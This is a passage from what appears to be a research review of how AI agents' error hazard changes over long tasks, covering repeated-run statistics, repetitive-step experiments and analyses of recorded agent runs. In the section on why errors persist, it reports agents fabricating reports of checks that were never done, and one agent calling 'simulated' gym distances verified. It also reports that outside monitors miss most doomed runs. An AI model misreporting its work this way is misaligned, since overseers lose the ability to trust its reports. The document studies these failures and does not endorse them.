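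The comparison doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. If an agent's average hazard from the start of a task never rises as the task goes on, doubling the task's length at most doubles the accumulated risk. A single run then needs a task at least twice as long to carry the same risk as two runs of the original task, so the shift is at least one doubling at every length. A shift reliably below one doubling is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard, though it doesn't show that the hazard rises at every point.

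Economists face a similar problem when an event can happen to the same person more than once, and Zhao notes that they solve it by observing several spells for each person. Repeated runs of a task give less information than this because they all have the same human time.

### How often runs agree

METR's repeated runs of the same task agree much more often than they would if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected under that assumption. The expected share is high because, under any model, an agent nearly always passes the very short tasks and nearly always fails the very long ones.

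Nguyen and Fithian add a correlation between runs to their item-response model so that an agent's eighth run at a task counts for less than its first. They keep this correlation separate from the task's general difficulty because an agent can have a strength or weakness on a task that other agents lack. They do not connect the correlation to the hazard.

High agreement between runs is evidence for a large k and against a constant hazard. For example, suppose an agent's success curve is log-logistic with β = 1, and consider tasks as long as its T50. If every task has a constant hazard, the agent's chances on individual tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and six runs all succeed or all fail on only 29% of tasks. If k is 2, more tasks are close to certain success or certain failure, and six runs agree on 62%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 83%, which covers tasks of all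 lengths.

Merlet Echavarría (2026), in *The reliability gap*, used sets of four runs. Zhao reports that the length at which all four runs succeed half the time is, on average across models, 2.33 times shorter than T50 on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. By the same algebra that gives the pass² curve, this ratio is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard would make it 4. The observed ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. If all tasks of a given length were alike and the success curve were log-logistic with β = 0.8, the ratio would be about 8. Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratio as a gap between occasional and dependable success, and does not model what happens during a task.

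Outside METR's suite, failures also cluster on particular tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them.

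Other models were less consistent. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single runs but passed all 20 runs on only 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, passed 89% of tasks at least once and 11% every time, so its results varied between runs on more than three quarters of the tasks. Another language model plays the customer in each task, which may cause some of this variation. These tasks have no human completion times, so they can't be used to estimate k.

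### Zhao's estimates

Zhao estimated k from the individual runs METR has published, 41,629 on the original suite and 24,008 on TH1.1. The two suites share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between suites with no tasks in common. Zhao excluded crashed runs, tasks with only one run, and models with fewer than 60 remaining tasks, which left 33 models on the original suite and 20 on TH1.1.

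The estimate has three steps. Zhao first fits a log-logistic curve to the share of runs that succeeded on each task. The next step is to calculate, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. With c successes in n runs, this is

c(c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Four successes in six runs give 6 successful pairs out of 15, or 40%. Squaring the success rate of 4/6 would give 44%, which is too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself. Wang and colleagues say the general version of this formula is valid if earlier runs leave nothing behind that could affect later ones. Finally, Zhao slides the fitted curve left, without changing its slope, until it matches the average pair success rate. The size of this shift, in doublings, is the estimate of 1/k. Resampling whole families of similar tasks 1,000 times gives a 95% interval.

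Runs that METR launched together might have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. This would make tasks appear to differ more than they do, and the estimate of 1/k would be too low. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches, starting a new batch whenever no run had begun for an hour, and repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches.

No model's interval for 1/k lies entirely above 1 on either suite, under any main variant of the analysis, so Zhao finds no evidence of a falling within-task hazard. This result is weak by itself because the method had little chance of detecting a falling hazard. In Zhao's model k is at least β, so 1/k can't exceed 1/β. OpenAI's o4-mini has a 1/β of 1.08 on the original suite, so a falling hazard would mean a 1/k between 1 and 1.08. The model's interval for 1/k is too wide to fit in that range, because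 its upper end is more than 1.4 times its lower end.

The intervals that lie entirely below 1 are more informative. Zhao looked separately at frontier models, meaning those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's own fits. On the original suite, all five frontier models have intervals below 1 when the pairs come from different batches. On TH1.1, only five of the ten frontier models have enough such pairs, and three of those five have intervals below 1. The table gives some of these estimates.

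| Model and suite | β | 1/k, pairs from different batches | 95% interval | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, original suite | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5, original suite | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 | 1.8 |

Repeated runs are most informative when β is below 1, because a single success curve then can't show whether the hazard rises or falls. For o4-mini, the curve allows any k from 0.92 upwards, and the repeated runs raise that lower limit to about 1.3. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate also favours a rising hazard, but the interval still includes a constant hazard.

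Even a k of 1.3 would matter in practice. Doubling a task's length would multiply the accumulated risk by 2.5, so an agent with a 90% chance of success on a one-hour task would have a 77% chance on a two-hour task of the same kind, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

### How the source of human times changes the result

The result on TH1.1 depends on which tasks Zhao includes. With all pairs of runs on all tasks, nine of the ten frontier models have intervals below 1. With only the tasks that METR timed people on, none of the ten do. On the original suite, the same restriction reduces the count from five of five to three.

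Part of the change probably comes from a loss of precision. METR timed people on hardly any of the longest tasks, so the set restricted to timed tasks contains few that a frontier model is likely to fail. But the estimates also change. Over all models on TH1.1, the median 1/k is 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with only timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose lengths METR estimated. Both groups give a higher value separately than together, though the last median covers only 13 of the 20 models.

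Combining two groups of tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose that tasks with estimated lengths are harder for agents than timed tasks of the same listed length, and that they make up a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. The combined success curve then falls more steeply than either group's curve, because the share of harder tasks rises with length. A smaller shift then matches the pair success rate, so 1/k comes out too low. Zhao names a change in the mix of tasks and errors in human times as possible explanations, but could not determine whether either is responsible.

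### Other assumptions behind the estimates

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Zhao states that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and that Zhao personally checked the proofs and results. Readers can check the identity for the pass² curve by hand, but the estimates depend on more choices, including a fitting procedure that differs from METR's, and on conditions that the data can't confirm.

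Independence between runs is the most obvious of these. Zhao compared pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no more agreement within batches, on average over all models. The test would probably miss a moderate problem, since in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1 it detected the excess at most 13% of the time. But a correlation of that size would not overturn the frontier results. Bringing any frontier model's estimate up to 1 would take a correlation of at least 0.26 on TH1.1 and at least 0.57 on the original suite. For the original suite's frontier models, the test is too imprecise to rule out even a correlation of 0.57. The estimates from different batches avoid the problem unless something also makes runs agree across batches.

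The choice of which tasks to rerun can also bias the estimate of 1/k. If METR reran hard long tasks more often than others, the tasks with several runs would not have the same mix of difficulties at every length. In Zhao's two worked examples of such selection, a true 1/k of 1 appears as 1.14 and 1.73, which would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. In another example, removing tasks that every model passes or every model fails turns a true value of 1 into 1.69, so Zhao does not count the analyses that filter tasks this way as evidence.

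Random errors in human times probably make the evidence for a rising hazard look weaker than it is. They flatten the success curve, so the curve has to shift further to match the pair success rate. Using Barry's estimates of these errors, Zhao's tentative correction lowers the frontier models' median 1/k from 0.39 to 0.34 on the original suite and from 0.52 to 0.43 on TH1.1. The correction assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. If METR instead gave many tasks the same round figure and their true times scatter around it, the shift needs no correction.

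A systematic error in the human times could have the opposite effect to random error. Because METR leaves out failed attempts, the recorded times of long tasks are probably too short by a larger factor than those of short tasks. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the people METR timed could give up on tasks when they were making no progress, and most effectively had to stop after eight hours. Suppose a task that really takes four times as long as another has a recorded time only three times as long. Two doublings of the true time then appear as 1.58 doublings of the recorded time, and a constant hazard produces a 1/k of 0.79. An error of this size could explain the median among timed tasks on TH1.1, but not the values of 0.3 to 0.4 on the original suite.

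The estimates also assume that the success curve is log-logistic, despite the plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Zhao tried a version that assumes only that success falls with length, and every interval included 1. Sets of three runs should give the same k as pairs, but the two estimates differ significantly for 5 of 20 models on TH1.1 and 3 of 31 on the original suite, so the statistical model doesn't describe every agent well. Restricting the analysis to tasks of at least eight minutes, which removes part of the plateau, changes little. Four of the five frontier models on the original suite still have intervals below 1, as do nine of ten on TH1.1.

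Zhao calculated hundreds of intervals without correcting for the number of tests. The five frontier models on the original suite also attempted many of the same tasks, so their results are not independent. If the suite contains unusually many tasks that current models always pass or always fail, every model's k will be too high.

### Rising risk or faster-growing difficulty

Even if all the estimates are right, a k above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. Zhao points out that the difficulty of tasks may instead grow faster than the time they take humans. Both explanations imply the same results for repeated runs.

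Suppose the hazard is constant during each task but twice as high on tasks that are twice as long. It is 0.2% per minute on a 30-minute task, giving an accumulated risk of 0.06, and 0.4% per minute on a 60-minute task, giving 0.24. Two runs of the 60-minute task carry a total risk of 0.48, which a single run reaches on an 85-minute task. The pass² curve is therefore shifted by half a doubling of task length, and the estimate of k is 2 even though the hazard is constant during every task.

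The estimate would also be 2 if the hazard fell during every task, with a k of 0.5, and the difficulty factor Z grew with task length to the power 1.5. Repeated runs measure how fast the agent's total risk grows with task length, and that growth reflects both how the hazard changes within a task and any change in difficulty between tasks.

There are two reasons to expect difficulty to grow faster than human time on METR's suites. First, human times include overhead. If a ten-minute task and a one-hour task each include five minutes of overhead, the second takes six times as long but contains eleven times as much work. Second, long tasks may require skills that short ones don't, and an agent that lacks a skill will fail every run of a task that needs it. In Zhao's model, such consistent failures raise k, even if the agent's risk of failure didn't change during the run.

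To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the length of a single kind of task and record where the errors occur.

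## Experiments that count errors step by step

Several researchers have given language models tasks that consist of one simple step repeated many times. Long tasks then contain the same kind of work as short ones, and the experimenter knows the right answer at every step, neither of which is true of METR's data. This lets the experimenter measure the hazard directly by counting first errors at each step.

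### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues set out to measure execution alone, meaning how reliably a model carries out a plan it already has. They gave each model a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary stays in the context and the words supply the plan, so the model needs no outside knowledge and does no planning of its own.

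The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models from Alibaba and Google with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, so its hazard must have averaged more than 4.5% per turn, well above its error rate on the first turn.

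Part of this rise may come from the arithmetic, because the steps are not quite identical. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a lookup but no addition. After 100 turns the total is typically several hundred, which makes the additions slightly harder.

Turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, also declined over successive turns. Unlike the hazard, it includes runs that have already gone wrong. *LUMINA* (2026), which tested Qwen3 models in three simple simulated worlds, found step accuracy above 60% on tasks where success was almost zero. This is not evidence of a rising hazard, because a constant step accuracy of 60% would give a success rate of 0.6% on ten steps.

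### Errors that lead to more errors

Turn accuracy could decline because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain errors at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record contains no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn comes from length, and any further loss as they add errors comes from the errors.

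Sinha and colleagues found that with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, but larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect. Adding errors to the record lowered accuracy even in these three. This effect, self-conditioning, did not go away in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

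Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether all or none of the earlier answers were wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible cause is that their reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the context, so they approach each turn afresh. Asking models without this training to write out their reasoning did not prevent self-conditioning.

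Telling Gemma3 models to recheck the total on every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context worked better for Gemma3 12B. Older turns can be removed in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs for the next turn, which is rarely the case in a software project.

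Self-conditioning can't change the shape of the success curve in this experiment, because a run fails at its first mistake and the effect begins only after a mistake. The curve depends on how accurate a model is when it has made no errors so far. That accuracy declined as the task got longer in the smaller models and hardly at all in the largest. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. Wang and colleagues cite the experiment as consistent with a hazard that rises after errors.

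### The longest runs

To compare the leading models of 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not sum more than six words, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, could sum more than 100. The table gives the longest list for four other reasoning models and the average error rate per step that would produce 80% success at that length.

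| Model | Steps at 80% success | Average error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A single length per model can't show whether errors occurred evenly along the list or mostly near its end. Accuracy also changed when Sinha and colleagues divided the same number of steps into turns in different ways, with no consistent pattern across model families.

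These models are more than a year old, and current models can probably manage much greater lengths than those in the table. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On one group of tasks, Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with few stages. Fable 5.1 declined by a similar amount in Anthropic's Claude Code. Astra declined least in OpenAI's Codex. Current models therefore still score lower on longer tasks, and the size of the drop depends on the harness, the software in which the model runs. But the stages differ from one another, so a hazard can't be calculated from these scores.

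### Success that drops faster than an exponential

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of 2025 on three repetitive tasks, without tools. The models had to replace every letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, add two long numbers, and multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. Most models attempted about 100 problems at each length.

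Exponential decay fit none of the 19 success curves from the tests. Success stayed near 100% on short problems and then dropped more steeply than an exponential. Hou and colleagues compared four two-parameter curves that can take this shape. The stretched exponential, also called the Weibull curve, fit best in 14 of the 19 cases.

They place the cliff at the length where half of the answers are correct. This length ranged from 7 to 344 positions, and the table gives some of the values.

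| Model | Letter replacement, 13-letter alphabet | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 letters | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 letters | 73 digits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 letters | 344 digits |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 letters | 244 digits |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 letters | 79 digits |

Hou and colleagues measured the steepness of the cliff by taking the difference between the lengths with 80% and 20% success and dividing it by the length with 50% success. Their values run from 0.61 to 1.55, all steeper than the 2.0 of an exponential curve. On a Weibull curve, these values correspond to shapes from about 3 down to 1.3. A mixture of easy and hard problems, each with a constant hazard, can't produce shapes above 1.

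However, the error rate may not rise during an answer. Each length is a separate problem, and Hou and colleagues' preferred formula makes the error rate depend on the string's total length, not on the position within it. A model might convert the fifth letter less reliably in a 200-letter string than in a 20-letter one because, from the start, it has more text to keep apart. The hazard could then be constant within each string but higher in longer strings, and the prefix assumption would fail even though every step is of the same kind.

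Hou and colleagues also propose a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which whether one position is correct affects all the others. The model produces a cliff because they assume these influences keep the same strength as the string gets longer. They present it as a description of the errors, without settling what causes them.

Splitting a problem into parts also tests whether the hazard is constant. Splitting makes no difference if the hazard is constant, helps if it rises, and hurts if it falls. On Pauli strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% success rate at about 80 positions when it worked on the whole string, 136 when it solved two halves separately, and 155 with three parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it combined two correct halves wrongly about 18% of the time. These results contradict the forum post's advice against splitting, at least for work that divides cleanly.

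*SepSeq* (2026) found a similar sharp drop in copying accuracy. One Qwen3 model correctly copied all lists of up to 256 numbers, but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers. Even if every list in the second group had contained 512 numbers, a constant hazard would have implied a success rate of only 37% for lists of 256.

These cliffs seem to conflict with *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which mostly found a constant hazard. But that paper compared only a few curves, so a mildly rising hazard, such as one with a Weibull shape of 1.3, could have looked constant.

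### Different hazards within one step

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, examines the parts of a step separately. A model, usually Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processes a ledger of 400 records. For each record it writes a running count, copies a code in capitals and adds two numbers. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. Serval counts errors in successive stretches of the ledger, because the share of error-free runs can decline whether the error rate is constant or rising.

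In 20 runs, the model never miscounted. Its hazard for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per record in every stretch of the ledger, although the data can't rule out that it doubled. Its hazard for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first 200 records to 1.1% in the rest. One hazard can therefore rise while another seems constant in the same run, and a combined error rate would hide the difference.

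The rise came partly from the design of the task. A code can't reappear after 300 records until the run has passed record 300, so the hardest duplicates come late. The model did not get worse at noticing codes that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it mistook new codes for old ones more often, with 1 error among 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 among 3,740 in the second. This fits the idea that the hazard rises when later steps depend on more of the earlier ones.

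Self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation. When it had made no earlier error of any kind, the model made 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 records before record 200 and 5 in 385 records after it. The rate rose about twelvefold, though that figure is based on only eight errors.

The model's perfect count failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record. On one of the two computers used, 63% of all lines had a wrong count. In another test, Serval added ten to one of the model's earlier counts, and every run continued from the false number. A reminder of the true count before every record corrected all 20 runs within two records. With irrelevant text still arriving, a single reminder restored the count for at least five records in only 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

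Larger models recognized duplicates better. After record 173, the hazard was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. The largest model's results also resembled a falling hazard. Of its 20 runs, 5 had an error within the first 25 records and 6 had none in all 400. If the hazard had been constant and a quarter of the runs had failed by record 25, only about 1% would have reached record 400 without an error, compared with the 30% observed. A mixture of easy and hard runs could produce the same pattern, and Serval recommends confirming it before anyone relies on it.

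*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), whose tests include the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, also divides errors into types. It separates wrong words from omitted or added words, which shift the rest of an answer out of alignment with the correct one. This distinction substantially changed the interpretation of an earlier measurement.

### A million steps with correction from outside

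Software around the model can also correct errors before they enter the record. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models working alone had solved it reliably with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

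Their system chooses each move using separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, because these are more often wrong.

Suppose each vote is correct with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. The answer that first gets v votes ahead is then correct with probability

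1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

If the model errs once in 1,000 answers, roughly its rate on answers of normal length, and a move needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, the system chooses a wrong move about once in a billion steps. Half of all runs would contain an error after 693 moves without voting, and after about 690 million with it. In the actual run, every move was correct. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes.

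The experiment shows that voting can greatly reduce the hazard without a better model. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move stayed about the same as they added disks. This constant hazard is a consequence of the design, because every call starts with a short context and almost no history, so neither earlier errors nor a growing context can affect the error rate. The experiment therefore does not show how the hazard changes in an ordinary agent.

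The calculation also assumes that wrong votes are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had favoured a wrong answer on even one move, further votes would have confirmed the mistake.

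Voting barely helped Gemma3 12B on Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. All the votes in that task came from a model that had read the same growing record, so they were probably more likely to contain the same mistake. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long puzzles with easy steps, similarly concludes that models need such tasks broken into parts to execute them stably.

### What identical steps leave out

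Identical steps make the hazard easy to measure, but they remove most of the reasons it might fall. The experimenters provide the plan, so a model can't ruin a run by choosing a bad approach at the start. The dictionary, the ledger's rules and the puzzle's strategy are available from the first step, so the model has little to learn that would make later steps safer. It also can't build up tests that catch errors sooner. Earlier errors, a longer context and more items to remember can still raise the hazard.

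These experiments are therefore much more likely to find a constant or rising hazard than a falling one. A model whose hazard rises while it adds numbers could still have a falling hazard on a software project, if it is more likely to fail when choosing a design than to lose track of its work later. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, where the plan can affect how many actions the model takes and how accurate each one is. Their measure of success also gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

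Meyerson and colleagues have begun to give some of the planning back to the models. In a preliminary trial on multiplying large numbers, agents proposed ways to divide the problem and voted on them before solving the parts. The results were promising, but multiplication has a single right answer that the parts can be checked against, unlike most decisions at the start of a long project.

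## What recorded runs show about errors and recovery

In three studies from 2026, readers examined recorded runs of agents working on software projects and judged where the agents went wrong. This takes judgment because, unlike when a model keeps a running sum, the right answer at each step isn't known in advance. The runs include the planning and repair that repetitive tasks leave out, but the results depend on what the readers counted as an error and which runs they read.

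### When fatal errors occur

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide the work. They gave each run to a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude, which followed a written protocol and looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that error and the visible failure, such as a wrong final answer, was 67% of the run. In 42% of the runs, the error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, it was a fabrication, such as a report of a check that no agent had performed.

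Language models are not very good at finding the first mistake in a failed run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on this task, using failed runs that people had already labelled. On software and command-line tasks, no model found the exact step in more than a third of the runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only 7% of the software runs. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude's choice was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of runs, but most of those runs were only about ten steps long.

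In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from seven models in three harnesses. This study is separate from Zhao's work on repeated runs. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, two readers marked three points: the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent made no successful correction (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). People made the final decision on every label. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps.

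In one of these runs, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent began building a website in the wrong folder. It had committed to that folder by step 6, but the first error message didn't appear until step 23. In the survival reading, the run failed at step 2 because the agent never recovered from the error it made there. An observer who waited for an error message would have recorded the failure at step 23, and a hazard calculated from such records would be far too low in the early steps.

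A hazard that started high and then fell would produce early errors, but failed runs alone can't establish that this happened, because they leave out the runs that survived. Zhao and colleagues also report enough about their 610 successful runs for a rough estimate of the hazard. All the runs together contain about 63,000 steps, and the failed ones average 42 steps, which leaves an average of about 22 for the successful ones. If each failed run is counted only up to its fatal error, the agents took about 10,800 steps in total during the first seven steps of each run and about 16,600 after that. Half of the 1,184 fatal errors occurred in each period, so the hazard was about 5.5% per step at first and 3.6% later.

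This drop of about a third is compatible with a constant hazard within every task. Suppose that all runs are equally long, and that agents succeed at half of the tasks 5% of the time and at the other half 63% of the time, which gives the overall success rate of 34%. With a constant hazard in each task, the median fatal error comes 26% of the way through, because most failures are on the hard tasks and happen early there. Step 7 of a 27-step run is also 26% of the way through. (If all the tasks were equally hard, a constant hazard would put the median at 37%.)

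Other evidence suggests that early trouble in a run is mostly a sign that the task is hard. Wang and colleagues cite a preprint by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues on programs that predict whether a run will fail. Those programs seem to work well when the data combine many tasks, but early in a run they can hardly distinguish good attempts at a single task from bad ones.

Errors look earlier in the recordings than they are, partly because failed runs go on long after the fatal error. The error therefore comes after a smaller fraction of the run than it would if the agent stopped promptly. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or crashed. If many of the runs that timed out went wrong late, leaving them out explains part of the drop in the hazard.

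### Why errors persist

Agents often have the information they need to correct an error. In 68 (72%) of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of these runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

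Agents responded to the problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so an agent stuck in a loop soon entered a slightly different one. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough for recovery in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the error was already in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

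No response removed the error, partly because of how the study was designed. Claude had to record an error that persisted to the final failure, which ruled out any error the agents had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human label, the agents had corrected the human-labelled error before making another one.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed ones. They conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

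Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, though. A successful run has no point of no return, so the agent has the whole run to respond to an error. In the failed runs, the median interval between the fatal error and the point of no return was one step, and the first visible sign of the error typically appeared after that point, too late for the agent to recover.

Whether an agent notices an error depends heavily on the error's form. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an experiment in which Obada Kraishan planted faults in agents' tools. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%. False assumptions about the task or the computer were the largest group of fatal errors on Terminal-Bench, at 31%, and they often produce no error message. One agent read "sudo: not found", which means that a program is missing,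 as a sign that it lacked permission to create a folder, and created the folder somewhere else.

An outside monitor does not easily make up for this. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no return. Even when the monitor was given the task's requirements, it caught only 29% of the runs that had passed that point. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point.

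### How often agents recover

Two figures from these studies seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues report that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Rahman and colleagues had people label 2,518 runs on software, command-line and biology tasks, and found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

The first figure is the share of successful runs that contained an error, and the second is the share of runs with an error that succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, 71% of the 610 successful runs is about 433. Adding the 1,184 failures gives about 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27% succeeded. This is close to the 30.5% reported by Rahman and colleagues, but the two studies are not independent, because both took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer. They also define errors differently. About 43% of the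 failures in the study by Rahman and colleagues had no single first mistake, so the 30.5% excludes them.

The recovery rate varies greatly with the kind of task. Rahman and colleagues report that after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software-engineering runs but only 19% of command-line runs. They think recovery is easier in software projects because tests expose errors and confirm repairs. They call these comparisons "directional" because the samples are small, and the software tasks may also have been easier. If their explanation is right, an agent's hazard depends partly on how much feedback its environment gives on its work.

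Errors also cluster. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues produced by planting errors, but the pattern in recorded runs could also have other causes. Hard tasks contain more errors of every kind, so a step that follows an error is more likely to come from a hard task.

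The same problem affects an older result that Wang and colleagues cite. It comes from the paper that introduced SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit code. When GPT-4 tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After a failed attempt, the chance of eventual success dropped to 57.2%. The failure may have made the model more likely to fail again, but the edits that failed also tended to be harder from the start, so their success rate would have been lower anyway.

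Comparing runs of the same task by the same model removes most of this ambiguity. Wilson Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* does this with repeated runs on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. An agent's next tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate from the usual sequence if its previous call had deviated. This is better evidence that one deviation leads to another, though a deviation is not always an error.

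Clustering does not make the hazard rise throughout a run. If an agent on software tasks makes new errors and escapes from old ones at constant rates, the share of wrong steps climbs from 3.0% to about 4.8% within five steps and then stays there. On command-line tasks, it levels off at about 11%. The two-state model of recovery also has fixed rates, so its error rate levels off too. The error rate would keep rising only if the agent made new errors more often or escaped from old ones less often as the task went on.

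Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the errors in recorded runs into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This share could have fallen because consequences of earlier errors became more common, even if the number of new errors per step did not fall.

A return to correct steps also does not mean that the agent has recovered. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the readers judged the last step correct. An agent can write flawless code based on a wrong assumption, so the error rate per step can return to normal while the run remains certain to fail, and a hazard estimated from wrong steps would not reflect this.

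Most of the Terminal-Bench runs come from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer agents do much better. Zhao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and harness, and none passed more than 45% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues list a success rate of 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version with a different set of tasks.

The improvement could come from fewer errors or from better recovery. About 90% of the older agents' runs contained an error, and 27% of those runs succeeded. With the same recovery rate, an agent would succeed in 82% of its runs if only 25% of them contained an error. If 90% of its runs contained an error, it would have to recover in 80% of those runs to match that success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes better than an older version of GPT-4, which suggests that recovery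 has contributed, but success rates can't show how much.

### Whether success falls faster than geometrically

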